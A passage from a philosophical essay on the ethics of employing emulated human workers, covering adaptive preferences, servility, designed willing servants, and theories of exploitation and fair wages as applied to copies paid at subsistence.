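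Much smaller advantages would be enough when wages are at subsistence. Suppose the self-sacrificing clan does 10 per cent more work for the same $10 in annual running costs. A year of ordinary work then costs it $9.09, and competition pushes the price down to that. An ordinary worker who does the same work as last year, just as well, now earns 91 cents less than she needs to keep running, even though nobody has threatened her.

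Shulman says the basis for members' willingness isn't essential. Some might share Parfit's view of survival and regard deletion as a lost evening. That view is not especially rare. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards saying that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer leaned towards saying that she dies. He acknowledges that the survey didn't ask about the relevant case, in which someone dies while a copy of her lives on. Others might fear death but accept it for a cause, like a soldier who would die for her country, and would do so a hundred million times if her copies could carry on her projects.

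Even someone who cares only about her own future selves has a reason to change them. If she is about to become two copies and values both equally, the copies will probably satisfy her wishes best if each values the other as much as itself. She might therefore use training to make them less selfish than she is.

Nearly all the evidence for this is theoretical, and Shulman calls his paper a very brief sketch. He assumes strong competition. The advantage is greatest in jobs that can be split into short tasks, though he suggests saving a new file of a copy once it has learned what a longer job requires. He also expects the pressure to operate between countries, which would make one country's rules hard to maintain.

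If he is right, the willing workers needn't be the docile ones that Caplan predicted. Someone who accepts Parfit's views, a patriot and a woman who thinks her life is worthless would all accept deletion, though their consent may differ greatly in quality. A firm that hires on price has no reason to care which it gets.

Such clans wouldn't necessarily be poor, either. Shulman points out that a clan with shared and stable values could limit its copying and keep more of the profit from its improvements. If the clan in the example did the work of 10,000 ordinary workers and charged just under $10 for each worker's share, it would make a profit of about $9,000 a year. But the money would go to the clan's shared aims, and the short-term copies who earned it would no longer exist when it was spent.

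### The fox who never liked grapes

People sometimes accept bad terms because they have lost hope of better ones. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that an adaptive preference forms when someone's wants shrink to fit her options without her noticing, and he contrasts this with deliberately learning to want less.

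The diagnosis fits shaping well. A copy who has been through nine rounds of disappointment and now says she never cared about evenings has probably stopped wanting what she couldn't have, as the fox did. It doesn't fit a selected worker who already preferred all work and no leisure when she had a $100 job and could have had both. Her preference is real, and there is nothing wrong with her judgement, but the firm chose her because such preferences are very rare, so her willingness isn't evidence that workers in general don't want leisure.

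However, a firm looking for people who will accept $10 is likely to find people who have learned from poverty or mistreatment to expect very little. If the original's preferences had adapted to such hardship before the firm scanned her brain, all her copies inherit them, even though none of the copies went through the hardship. The firm would then have 10,000 workers with adaptive preferences without having caused the hardship itself.

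Martha Nussbaum's approach depends less on how a preference arose. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes Jayamma, an Indian brick worker who carried heavy loads for less than the men earned and accepted this as the way things were. Nussbaum judges such a life against a list of things every person should be able to do, including live a normal lifespan, rest and have some control over her surroundings. A selected worker who can't afford an idle hour falls below that standard, however much she enjoys her work.

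Nussbaum cares about what people *can* do, so she wouldn't object to a worker who could take every evening off but never does. A margin above running cost therefore matters even for workers who wouldn't use it. If running a worker costs $10, a wage of $15 lets her choose whether to work evenings, but a wage of $10 doesn't. The approach is harder to apply to deletion, because although a normal length of life is a clear enough idea for humans, nobody knows what it would be for a copy made to do one afternoon's accounts.

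Serene Khader offers a more precise test in *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She looks for preferences that are inconsistent with basic flourishing, that people formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that we expect they would give up in better conditions and after reflection. Whether biological workers would give up a preference is usually guesswork, but an employer of emulations could start ten copies of the bookkeeper, give each the $200 that would let her live without working, and see what she does. That would cost $2,000, or 20 cents for each of its 10,000 workers. If all ten spend a year exploring and then ask for their jobs back, her liking for the work is probably genuine. If eight stay away, the firm has been relying on her lack of alternatives.

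Khader's test would identify many workers who were shaped to be willing, but it would miss a worker whose preferences had been edited skillfully. An engineer who knew about the test could make a worker love ledgers so much that she would still choose to work on them no matter how much money and free time she had.

### Serving someone without being servile

Thomas Hill's essay "Servility and Self-Respect" (1973) concerns people who think too little of their own moral standing. His best-known example, which Bales recounts in *Against Willing Servitude* (2024), is a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and makes love whenever he is in the mood. Hill thinks she lacks self-respect. On his account, a servile person doesn't understand her own rights or doesn't value them enough.

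Hill's criticism doesn't depend on how the wife became servile, so it can apply to a selected worker who never adapted to anything. Bales allows that the wife has probably absorbed an oppressive upbringing and that a newly designed mind wouldn't have, but he thinks servility alone is enough to impair autonomy. He would say much the same about a father extremely servile towards his children.

Two bookkeepers could accept the same $10 job for different reasons. One knows that her interests matter as much as the shareholders' and likes the work. The other thinks that people like her have no right to ask for more. An employer can tell them apart by asking what they believe they are entitled to, or by offering each a raise and seeing whether she says she doesn't deserve it. An employer who looks only for the lowest bid won't distinguish them and, if anything, will favour the second, because she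 won't complain when the terms get worse.

Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry about a more extreme case, in which people are tempted to build human-like minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their makers. According to Bales, they argue that someone who would give up her existence to satisfy a trivial human desire fails to recognise that she is equal to the people she serves.

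That argument applies to a short-term copy who ends so that a firm can close its books an hour earlier, but only if she thinks ending is a great loss. If she sincerely regards it as no worse than forgetting a party, she doesn't believe she is giving up her life for the accounts. She may be wrong about survival, but that mistake is different from thinking she doesn't matter. Shulman's soldier isn't servile either, if she shares the cause and would expect the same sacrifice from the others.

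### The argument for willing servants

There is a separate debate about minds that engineers design from nothing to enjoy serving. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making them, against what he took to be a consensus that this would simply be slavery. His robots are full persons, and his usual example loves clean laundry. The argument has four steps:

1. Slavery requires forcing someone to work against her will.
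2. Engineers could design a person from scratch who wants to do laundry, and who would therefore be working willingly.
3. Giving her that desire wrongs nobody, because she never had other desires for it to replace.
4. Her life would be worth living, and it is permissible to add such a life to the world even if better lives are possible.

The first step is weaker than it looks, because the 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery by the powers of ownership and doesn't mention the slave's will. Petersen could accept that definition and keep his conclusion, because he doesn't think anyone may own a person. He suggests that people could commission a robot, much as they pay an obstetrician to help deliver a baby, and that the robot could leave whenever it chose.

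The philosopher Mark Walker disputes the second step. He imagines a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, who leaves the assembly line wanting above all to look after two particular children, Jack and Jill. In a passage quoted in Petersen's *Designing People to Serve*, Walker calls her a "happy slave" because her makers have robbed her of the chance to choose her own life plan.

Petersen replies that everyone starts life with desires they didn't choose. If a designed person with a powerful urge to sculpt is free, he argues, so is one with an equally powerful urge to wash clothes. He also imagines natural selection giving humans in the far future the same desires that an engineer could install. If someone built an exact duplicate of one of those humans, it would be strange to call the human free and the duplicate unfree. Kant forbids using a person merely as a means, but Petersen says the servant's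 employer respects her ends too, since clean laundry is one of them.

Bales thinks the history of a desire matters. He borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which a dean hypnotises an easy-going scholar named Beth into having the same devotion to work as her colleague Ann. The two women now have much the same psychology, but only Ann's devotion is her own. Petersen can answer that Beth had other desires first and his robots didn't. Bales therefore gives two reasons why a desire that has been there from the start can also impair autonomy.

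One reason comes from Mele, who counts a desire as compelled if its owner is practically unable to shed it. Humans may be born with a few such desires, such as hunger, but they also have many others, while Bales's servants have only desires connected with serving. He assumes that they are as intelligent as humans, enjoy the work, do nothing immoral and can leave at any time. The other reason, which Bales prefers, is that their makers treat them with disrespect by designing all their desires to serve somebody else's. Such a servant vacuums because a human wants a clean room and drives because a human wants to be somewhere else, but the human's life doesn't revolve around her.

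This second reason is convincing for a being whose only wish is to do what someone else wants, but less so for one who simply loves laundry, because her wish doesn't depend on her employer's. Bales says that much of his argument applies to her as well, but for her he has to rely more on how her makers chose the desire than on what it is.

Bales also attacks the third step, where Petersen argues that designing the laundry-lover can't harm her because she would otherwise never have existed. Bales replies that people can wrong each other without leaving anyone worse off. For example, a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to a healthier dish while she is away from the table may wrong her even if the change does her no harm. Bales concludes that there are strong reasons against making willing servants, though other considerations could outweigh them.

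The philosopher Bartek Chomanski argues, as summarised in *Can we design artificial persons without being manipulative?*, that making designed servants would be unethical because of their designers' manipulative attitude, even if the servants kept their autonomy and nobody suffered any net harm. The same paper extends the charge of manipulation to many other kinds of artificial person and looks for cases where a designer could avoid it. Chomanski's argument has the advantage of needing no theory of what makes a desire one's own. But it doesn't settle whether a servant's own agreement is valid, and a later employer may have had no part in designing her.

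One objection to the fourth step is that washing clothes all day is a poor life for a person. Petersen answers that it would be wrong to turn someone who could have lived like Socrates into a contented fool, but not to add a contented fool to the world. If adding lesser lives were wrong, he says, we should try to prevent the birth of most animals. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that a self-respecting person should be ready to reject other people's values, and even to rebel if they oppress her badly enough. In his view, makers who design that readiness out of a whole class of persons have done the moral equivalent of creating a master race and its slaves, even if the servants are delighted.

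### What changes when the servant is a copied human

Most of these objections don't apply to a bookkeeper who was selected for her willingness. She has childhood friends, opinions about music and perhaps family grudges that no engineer gave her. Bales makes a similar point about labradors, which people bred to fetch but which have many desires that don't depend on what humans want. His objection to the origin of a servant's desires partly applies, because the firm chose to create her rather than somebody else because she was compliant. But the firm only selected for a desire that she had already formed in her own life.

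Petersen's defence is weaker for emulations, because several of his replies depend on robots being unlike us. On the Aristotelian view, humans have a natural way of living well, and it is wrong to engineer them away from it. Petersen replies that robots have no such nature. But an emulation of a human brain has one if anybody does, including a need for company and rest. Another worry is that people who get used to willing servants will expect the same of everyone else. He answers that a laundry robot might look like a large laundry bin. That answer doesn't apply to an emulated bookkeeper, who is human and talks, jokes and complains like one.

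Petersen's defence also excludes editing in most cases. He says that it is wrong to change an existing person's desires into servile ones that she would have rejected, and that his argument covers only people designed from scratch. An edited copy of a human is much more like Beth than like a robot who never wanted anything except laundry, because she wakes up remembering that she loved her evenings and hated ledgers, and without the edit she would still feel that way. This is true even though a firm might claim that she is a new person because engineers changed the file before anyone ran it. Since Bales sets brainwashing aside as a separate problem, a firm that edits a copied human would find little support on either side of the debate.

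Petersen attaches conditions that many employers of emulations would fail to meet. He says that if a robot reasons its way out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue is slavery. If nudity became the fashion and there was no more laundry, people would owe the robot clothes dirtied just so it could wash them. He thinks turning the robot off would raise the same questions as euthanasia. A firm that restarts its bookkeepers from a saved moment and deletes them by evening gives them no time to reason their way out of wanting the work, and if demand for bookkeeping collapses, it owes them more than their pay. Gratitude for being made doesn't cancel these obligations. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create such minds would probably owe them more than they owe strangers.

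Suppose engineers have already edited a bookkeeper, and she now says she wants to work for $10. If her consent counts for nothing because somebody engineered it, she can't agree to any other job either, or to an operation that would restore her old character. Other people would have to decide everything for her, which wouldn't restore the autonomy she lost. It seems better to treat her refusal as final but her agreement as provisional, at least until she has had enough time and money to try something else. The firm that edited her shouldn't profit from her agreement in the meantime, because it produced that agreement. An employer who had no part in the editing and offers terms her old self would have accepted has much better grounds for relying on her consent.

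## Whether a competitive wage can be an unfair wage

A man who finds a hiker lost in the desert and charges her $1,000 for a bottle of water may save her life. She agrees to the price and gains from the deal, yet most people would say that he exploits her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) explains this with two baselines. She is better off than if they had never met, but worse off than if he had treated her fairly. Her complaint is about her share of the gain from the deal.

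In an economy of 100 workers, the last one, an emulated bookkeeper, adds $100 to yearly output and costs $10 to run, so employing her creates a gain of $90. At a wage of $100 she gets all of it, and at $11 she gets $1 and her employer gets $89. In an economy of 10,000 workers, the last one adds only the $10 she costs to run. Apart from whatever her existence is worth to her, hiring her then creates no gain for her employer to take too much of.

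### Corn for Dunkirk and an anchor at sea

The idea that the market price is the fair price is much older than economics. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas asked whether a man may lawfully sell a thing for more than it is worth, and by its worth he seems to have meant roughly its usual price. He did not object to profit, but he thought a seller who used fraud or a temporary monopoly to charge more was acting unjustly.

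John Locke was more explicit in a short tract called *Venditio*. On his account, a merchant may charge more because a good is scarce for everyone, but not because one buyer is desperate. In his example, a merchant may charge much more for corn at Dunkirk, where people are close to famine, than at Ostend, where conditions are normal. If he didn't, speculators would buy the corn and resell it at the higher price, and merchants who can't use profits in good markets to cover losses in bad ones soon stop trading. But if anchors usually sell for £100, a merchant may not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because the captain has to pay it.

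Both cases have equivalents in wages. If bookkeepers earn $100 everywhere else, an employer who offers $11 to one whose hosting ends at midnight is like the seller of the anchor. An employer who pays $10 when that is what bookkeepers earn everywhere is more like the corn merchant. Locke made it a condition that the people of Dunkirk be able to afford the corn. The equivalent condition for wages would be that the worker can live on her pay, which $10 only just allows.

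### The second rescuer

Wertheimer built a theory of exploitation on this idea in *Exploitation* (1996). Richard's *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* (*Business Ethics Quarterly*, 2021) retells its central example. Joe's car is stuck in a snowstorm. Jane would tow it out for as little as 50 denarii, and Joe would pay up to 100. If Jane is the only rescuer, she can charge 100. If another rescuer, Ann, turns up and the two don't collude, they undercut each other until the price is 50. Wertheimer thinks 50 is the fair price even if Ann never comes, because it is what Jane could charge if she had a competitor.

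On this account, Joe's lack of choice doesn't make the deal exploitative. If Jane is the only rescuer for miles and asks for 50, she profits from his bad luck without exploiting him. Wertheimer compares this with supermarkets. People must buy food or starve, but competition prevents any one shop from taking unfair advantage of that. So an employer doesn't exploit a bookkeeper merely because she must work or stop running.

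With 10,000 workers, a firm that pays the competitive wage of $10 passes Wertheimer's test. It also passes the economist Arthur Pigou's test. In 1920 he called it exploitation to pay workers less than the last worker adds to output. The firm would pass both tests no matter how poor its workers were.

The philosopher Jason Brennan, whom Richard quotes, defends such wages with the case of Unproductive Bob, an unskilled man in a poor region who can produce only $1 of value an hour. Brennan says that paying Bob $1 doesn't take advantage of him, because employing him offers nobody much advantage. A firm could say the same about its last bookkeeper. But Bob produces little because he lacks skills and equipment, while she is as good at her job as the bookkeepers who used to earn $100. Her work adds only $10 because 9,999 others are already doing it. Since they are copies, any of them could be called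 the last, so the $10 depends on the number of bookkeepers rather than on her ability.

The snowstorm example also overstates how much competition helps people in need, because the newcomer competes with Jane. If two rescuers have one tow rope each and three stranded drivers are all willing to pay 100, the drivers bid against each other and the price rises to 100, which is fair by Wertheimer's standard. Copying emulated workers is like adding stranded drivers. A high towing price at least brings more tow trucks onto the road. A low wage similarly stops people making more copies, but it does nothing for the copies who already exist.

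### Whether the account clears the employer or the whole arrangement

*Are we all exploiters?* (Ferguson 2020) quotes Wertheimer's definition of the fair price as the one that an informed and "unpressured" seller would get from an informed and unpressured buyer. A worker who will stop running if she turns the job down hardly seems unpressured. But if she alone had no such worry, the wage would still be $10, because plenty of others would take the job at that wage. If all 10,000 workers had the $200 that would let them live without working, the wage might be quite different. If none of them would then do the accounts for less than $15, firms would employ about 4,444 of them at that wage, and the rest would live on their savings.

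Wertheimer seems to have intended the narrower reading. He wrote of "special vulnerabilities", such as being alone in a storm, and thought it unreasonable to expect the better-off party to make up for society's injustices in a single deal. He also conceded that a competitive price might not be a just price, all things considered. On his account, then, the individual employer isn't exploiting the workers, but the arrangement may still be unjust. This division of responsibility is sensible, because a firm that rents its machinery can't afford to raise pay unless other firms do too.

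However, the account oddly makes the fairness of a worker's pay depend on what other firms pay, even if nothing changes for her. Take a bookkeeper on a locked server whose employer always pays her $10. By this account, he underpays her by $90 when other firms pay $100, by $40 when they pay $50, and not at all when they too pay $10, although her life is the same in all three cases. In the last case she can still complain about the lock, but she has lost her complaint about pay only because everyone else has become as poor as she is. This counts against the account if it is meant to cover everything that can be unfair about pay, because comparing one employer with the others can't show that a wage they all pay is unfair.

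The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests fixing this by asking what the price would be in a *just* market. Snyder (2008), in *Needs Exploitation*, thinks this standard is too demanding for employers. To set wages in a sweatshop, they would have to work out how trade rules, colonialism and the local treatment of women had affected each worker's prospects, then pay what she could have demanded without those effects. In such a world, few people would do dull factory work except for very high pay, so hardly any employer could afford to pay that wage.

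A copy made last week has a much shorter history to correct, but its wage depends on how many copies there are. Finding the just wage therefore requires deciding how many copies a just world would contain, and we can't get that number from any theory of fair exchange. The just wage is $100 if a just world would contain 100 copies, but $10 if it would contain 10,000.

### Richard's two factories

Defenders of sweatshop wages, such as the philosopher Matt Zwolinski and the economist Benjamin Powell, often rely on the claim that a deal that benefits both sides can't be worse than no deal. According to Richard, they also rely on something like Wertheimer's account. They reason that if firms could afford a fairer wage, on any idea of fairness, a rival would already be offering it. On this view, the competitive wage is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so any fairer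 wage would harm someone, such as workers who would lose their jobs.

Richard argues that a fairer wage can exist even at equilibrium, and imagines two factories to show it. Corporate Factory hires workers in a competitive labour market and then tells them what to do. In Competition Factory, each worker rents a place on the assembly line for the day, buys a half-finished widget from the worker before her, adds a screw from a competing screw shop, and sells the widget to the worker after her. Every exchange there has a competitive price, so it is fair by Wertheimer's standard. But the workers waste so much time haggling that the factory produces far less. Corporate Factory is more efficient because it suspends competition inside the building. Whoever keeps the savings gains from a lack of competition, which Wertheimer's account was supposed to condemn. An arrangement can therefore be efficient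 without being fair by Wertheimer's standard.

Richard says that Corporate Factory pays higher wages than Competition Factory, so "fairer" describes how people reach the price, not how much the workers earn. The example therefore doesn't show how the bookkeepers could earn more than $10. If haggling cut a bookkeeper's income from $10 to $8, her wage would be fairer but too low to cover the cost of running her. The example weakens the claim that no fairer division could exist, but it gives the worst-paid workers little basis for complaint.

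He then tries a more modest version of the account, on which a price is fair enough as long as rivals were free to compete. His test case is a mining company that is the only employer in an isolated village and pays barely enough to live on, though it could pay more. Other firms are free to set up there but stay away because it is expensive. On this version the wage is fair, but it would be unfair if the company had used armed guards or friends in government to keep rivals away. An emulated equivalent would be a data centre whose connection is too slow for any worker to move her file out. Anyone who says the company has done nothing wrong in such a case needs a theory of who may own what and how they may use it. That is a substantive view about justice, which defenders of market wages had hoped to do without.

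Richard's last argument is about blackmail. If blackmail were legal, a market in secrets might develop, with insurance and a going rate, and that might be efficient in some respects. People would still think blackmail unfair and might reasonably ban it, so efficiency doesn't settle what the law should allow. But blackmail is an awkward comparison for wages because its price isn't what most people object to, as Richard remarks.

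Suppose the law in this example caps copying at 10,000 workers and then transfers $5 a year from the owners to each worker. Output stays at $200,000. Both before and after the transfer, nobody can gain without someone else losing. Both outcomes are therefore efficient, so we can't use efficiency to decide which is fairer.

Richard concludes that one can reasonably think a competitive wage is unfair and still oppose interfering with it. The philosopher David Faraci had defended a similar view about employers who could pay more but don't. More than half of the workers would lose their jobs under a $15 minimum wage, which is a serious reason not to impose one on its own, even for someone who thinks $10 is too little.

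### Looking at need instead

If neither competition nor efficiency makes a wage fair, something else has to serve as the standard. One candidate is a worker's average output rather than what the last worker adds. Another is a decent minimum, which for illustration could be $15, enough for a bookkeeper to keep running and take her evenings off. The three standards give very different results:

| Workers | Competitive wage | Shortfall from what the last worker adds | Shortfall from average output | Shortfall from a $15 minimum |
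|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| 400 | $50 | $0 | $50 | $0 |
| 2,500 | $20 | $0 | $20 | $0 |
| 10,000 | $10 | $0 | $10 | $5 |

Nobody is ever underpaid if a fair wage is what the last worker adds to output, but everyone always is if it is the average output per worker, and the shortfall is then largest for the workers who have $90 a year to spare. The decent minimum is the only standard by which just the workers with nothing left over are underpaid, which is a good reason to take accounts based on need seriously.

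In *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003), Ruth Sample argues that exploiters degrade people by failing to respect their value while profiting from them. They can do this by treating someone's unmet needs as a business opportunity, or by trading in a part of a person that ought not to be for sale, as if it were interchangeable with any other. The second charge could apply even to employers who pay emulations generously, because they can order a thousand more copies of the same bookkeeper whenever they like.

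A firm that rents its land and machinery, pays $10 and makes no profit can fairly answer the complaint about needs by saying that it isn't enriching itself at the worker's expense. But lack of money doesn't excuse treating her as a spare part, because the firm could ask before deleting her at almost no cost. The duty to meet her remaining needs would pass to those who do profit from her work, and perhaps to anyone else who knows about those needs and can help. Snyder finds this kind of appeal to respect too vague, because it doesn't explain why employers in particular owe so much to their workers, or why they owe one wage and not another.

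### Debbie and the bookkeepers

Snyder starts from a duty to help other people reach a decent minimum, which most moral theories accept. Ordinarily we can choose whom to help and when, but he argues that the choice narrows once we make use of a particular person who depends on us. An employer must then give up as much of the benefit from a worker's labor as is reasonable until her basic needs are met. Those needs include enough freedom to form some idea of how she wants to live, so a wage that buys only the computing she needs to keep working wouldn't meet them.

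What an employer can reasonably be expected to provide depends partly on how dependent the worker is. Someone who hires a neighbour's child to wash a car doesn't owe the child a pension, but a full-time employer owes much more if the state provides nothing. Few people have ever depended on a job as heavily as an emulation with no savings. Snyder also thinks that short jobs create lighter duties than long ones. That is sensible for a car wash but not for a copy who exists only for a one-day job, because the job is her whole life. Her dependence is therefore a better guide to what she is owed than the length of her contract.

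Snyder argues that an employer may keep enough for a flourishing life but not for luxuries. He compares two employers. Bill is a billionaire who uses high unemployment to keep wages down. Debbie makes cheap widgets and would like to pay a living wage, but her competitors hire from the same pool of workers and use the same machines, and her margins are so thin that she would have to close the factory if she raised wages. Snyder thinks Bill exploits his workers, but that Debbie doesn't have to pay more, because she isn't morally required to choose between going bankrupt and doing wrong.

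Debbie still has duties. Snyder points to cheap benefits that large firms have provided, such as evening classes and small loans at Nike, better fire escapes in Adidas-Salomon's safety programme, and subsidised healthy food at Levi Strauss. Debbie could also look for customers who will pay extra for fairly made goods, and press for regulation that would bind her competitors too. If she employed emulations, she could give every worker her own file, pleasant virtual surroundings and storage instead of deletion. These would cost Debbie very little, and a worker on $10 a year might value the file more than a raise.

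This answer seems right, but it shouldn't excuse every firm that gives it. A firm that owns its machinery outright could pay more and stay open, so it is closer to Bill, at least if its owners live in luxury. Debbie also loses her excuse if she lobbies against a rule that would let her and her rivals raise pay together, because she would then be helping to cause the pressure that she says leaves her no choice.

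Snyder admits that if thousands of small shareholders split a large company's profits and none of them lives in luxury, nobody may have a strict duty to the workers. But he argues that a few large shareholders usually have most of the influence and much of the money, and that the others may still have a duty to work for better rules. The second point matters more for emulations, because only a rule that covers everyone could keep pay at $15 while clans offer to work for less.

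Critics doubt that need has much to do with fairness. Ferguson points out that two poor people can trade fairly even though neither can meet the other's needs, and that two rich people can trade unfairly. A bookkeeper on $10 who hires another to check her sums surely doesn't exploit her by failing to lift her out of poverty. Snyder can handle this case, because the bookkeeper who is hiring has nothing to spare. But the case of the two rich people shows that unmet need can't be the only thing that makes a price unfair. The locked-up bookkeeper who earns $20 when others earn $100 also has good reason to complain, even though all her needs are met.

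A more troublesome objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people may take more risks if they know others must cushion them against bad luck. An original could make penniless copies and leave their employers to support them. The encyclopedia suggests protecting only people who aren't to blame for their own vulnerability. That protects the copy, who took no risk, but the original still has the same incentive. A better rule would make whoever creates a copy pay in advance for part of her decent minimum. The people who made Debbie's workers would then be responsible for their having started with nothing, while Debbie would be responsible for how she treats them.

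### Excessive gains

Valdman (2009) argues in *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* that we have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from people who can't reasonably refuse our offers. Both the excessive benefit and the inability to refuse are needed for exploitation. Malmqvist and Szigeti (2025) illustrate this with a seller who charges thirsty hikers about what other customers pay for water. The hikers are vulnerable and would pay far more, but the seller takes only a modest profit, so it would be a mistake to say he exploits them.

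A bookkeeper who has no savings and can earn only $10 anywhere can't reasonably refuse to work. But the firm that hires her gets $10 of output for $10 of pay, so it doesn't benefit excessively. On Valdman's view, an employer who can't pay more doesn't need an excuse, because he isn't violating the duty not to benefit excessively from people who can't reasonably refuse.

It is harder to say what would make a gain excessive. Each side's share of the total gain is the wrong measure. In the encyclopedia's version of the desert case, the hiker values her life at $1 million, so she gets 99.9 per cent of the total gain even after paying $1,000 for the water. By that measure, she would be exploiting the seller. A bookkeeper who greatly values being alive gets nearly all the gain from a $10 job, and would still get most of it if her employer made a fortune from her work. A better test compares the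 exploiter's gain with what they gave up, or with what they could have charged someone who was free to refuse. At 10,000 workers, the owners of land and machinery receive an average of $10 per worker, which is as much as each worker earns. Whether that is excessive depends on what the owners are entitled to for their property.

Those owners may never have made her an offer. Malmqvist and Szigeti, in *Exploitation and Joint Action*, discuss cases in which one party exploits another and the benefit goes to someone else. A firm that collects the value of the bookkeepers' work and passes half of it on as rent might fit that description. If so, the firm's reply that it makes nothing from this is a reason to find out who does benefit rather than to drop the complaint.

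Inability to pay can therefore excuse the employer without making the wage fair. Ferguson separates blame from unfairness more sharply than most. He thinks one person wrongfully exploits another only if he gains unfairly and either believes that his gain wrongs the other person or is at fault for not realising it. Unfair gains for which nobody is to blame are common. Ferguson pays the same bus fare whether he badly needs to get to work or hardly cares, so on many theories either he or the bus company gets too much on most mornings, but it would be silly to blame anybody. A bookkeeper's wage could similarly be unfair even though no single employer is to blame for it, and someone would still have reason to change it.

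### What taking the job proves

Nearly all these arguments assume that the workers gain from the deal, usually because they accept it. Zwolinski says that taking a sweatshop job shows that a worker prefers it to her alternatives. That is hard to dispute as a claim about her choice when she takes the job, but researchers can test whether the job leaves her better off a year later.

Blattman and Dercon (2018), in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, ran an experiment with five firms in Ethiopia. The firms had more applicants than vacancies, so the researchers could assign applicants at random. One group received a factory job offer, another received $300 and business training, and a control group received neither. The training took a week, according to CDEP's *Ethiopia*, Columbia University's summary of the project.

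The job offer doubled people's exposure to factory work, but most of them quit within months. After a year, the offer had made no difference to their employment or income. The factories provided more and steadier hours than the alternatives, but pay was low, conditions were risky, and exposure to the work significantly increased health problems. The $300 and training raised earnings by 33 per cent and led to steadier hours. People preferred working for themselves to working in the factory once they had the means to do so.

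The applicants' choice may have been reasonable, since they mostly took factory work to get through a sudden setback, and a job can help with that without raising their income a year later. The results are also averages from five firms in one country, and some of those who stayed may have done well. Still, the trial is good evidence that people will accept a job that doesn't improve their income and may damage their health, and that the same people may do much better with a little capital.

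The Ethiopian workers could leave when the job disappointed them. An emulated bookkeeper paid $10 a year, just enough to run her, can't quit and keep running unless another job starts the same day, so a lack of resignations doesn't show that a firm's staff are content. Her acceptance does show that she would rather run than not, a choice that a factory job offer doesn't usually involve. But she might accept pleasant and dreary work alike, so her acceptance reveals little about the job. A researcher repeating the trial with emulations would need a control group with neither a job nor money, and would have to pay $10 a year to keep each member running until the final interviews.

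## Whether being created is a benefit that excuses low pay

A firm that makes its own workers has a defence of low pay that a factory owner lacks. When an emulated bookkeeper complains about earning $10 a year, the firm can answer that it would never have made her at a higher wage. She is glad to exist and nobody had to create her, so the firm thinks it has done her a favour. Its argument runs as follows:

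1. The firm may decide not to create the bookkeeper.
2. If it creates her and pays her $10, her life will be worth living.
3. She will endorse the arrangement, meaning that she would rather have been created on these terms than not at all.
4. Nobody else will be worse off.
5. If doing nothing is permissible, then an act that is worse for nobody, and that the person affected endorses, can't be wrong.
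6. So the firm may create her and employ her for $10.

The argument depends mostly on the general principle in step 5. Defenders of sweatshops rely on a very similar principle, although sweatshop workers existed before anyone hired them.

### The nonworseness claim

In *Sweatshops, Exploitation, and the Nonworseness Claim*, Kates (2022) introduces the puzzle with two imaginary electronics firms. People condemn Apple for making its products in Chinese sweatshops at the market wage, and praise Mapple for using automated factories in California. But Apple has given some poor people jobs they wanted, while Mapple has done nothing for them. If Mapple isn't acting wrongly, it is hard to see how Apple can be.

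The nonworseness claim, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that dealing with someone can't be worse than leaving her alone if one has a right to leave her alone, both sides gain and consent, and nobody else suffers. Wertheimer named the claim but rejected it. One objection is that a man who has no duty to marry must still treat his wife fairly if he does.

Zwolinski was more sympathetic. In 2007 he challenged critics of sweatshops to explain how giving poor workers a small benefit could be worse than giving them nothing, which is what most of us do. By 2012 he and Powell accepted that hiring someone can create new obligations towards her, but they argued that she can waive these to get the job.

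An option that is no worse than another can still be impermissible, because the two might both be wrong. Ferguson (2013), in *The Paradox of Exploitation*, therefore restates the puzzle as three claims that can't all be true: some deals benefit everyone involved and have everyone's consent; some of those deals are impermissible; and no such deal can be impermissible. He thinks the third claim is the obvious one to give up, but the firm's argument depends on it or something close to it.

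One could also keep the nonworseness claim and conclude that doing nothing is worse than it seemed. Berkey (2021), in *Sweatshops, Structural Injustice, and the Wrong of Exploitation*, argues that multinational companies have positive duties to the world's poor, so many sweatshop workers can be victims of wrongful exploitation. This reply doesn't carry over to creating workers, because it would mean that a firm acts wrongly whenever it declines to make another bookkeeper, even though it would have wronged nobody.

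### When doing some good is wrong

In "The All or Nothing Problem" (2017), the philosopher Joe Horton gives what looks like a counterexample to step 5. A building is about to collapse on two children. A bystander can save one or both, and in either case the rubble will crush his arms. He may save neither, because that sacrifice is too much to ask of anyone. But if he is going to lose his arms anyway, he must save both. Saving only one is therefore wrong, even though saving neither is permissible and saving one is better than that for a child and worse only for the bystander, who volunteers.

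A firm that creates a bookkeeper and withholds her file, when handing it over would cost almost nothing, resembles the man who saves one child. Pay is a harder case because a raise costs the firm money. According to Kates, Horton's answer for sweatshops is that a company can raise pay until it would do no better than if it had hired nobody, and that help on those terms costs it nothing. That principle could raise a bookkeeper's pay to $100 a year if her work is worth that much, but it adds nothing if her work is worth $10. Because the principle concerns sparing people significant harm, it applies only once she is running and never requires a firm to create anybody.

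The building case shows that a beneficial act can be wrong, but not what would be wrong with a low wage. In *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, Faraci thinks the wrong is unfairness. In Faraci's example, Owner pays Employee too little to meet his basic needs, although she could pay more and still make a profit. Employee accepts because he has no better option. On what Faraci calls the Reasonable View, Owner acts wrongly, but other people shouldn't do anything that would make her withdraw the job.

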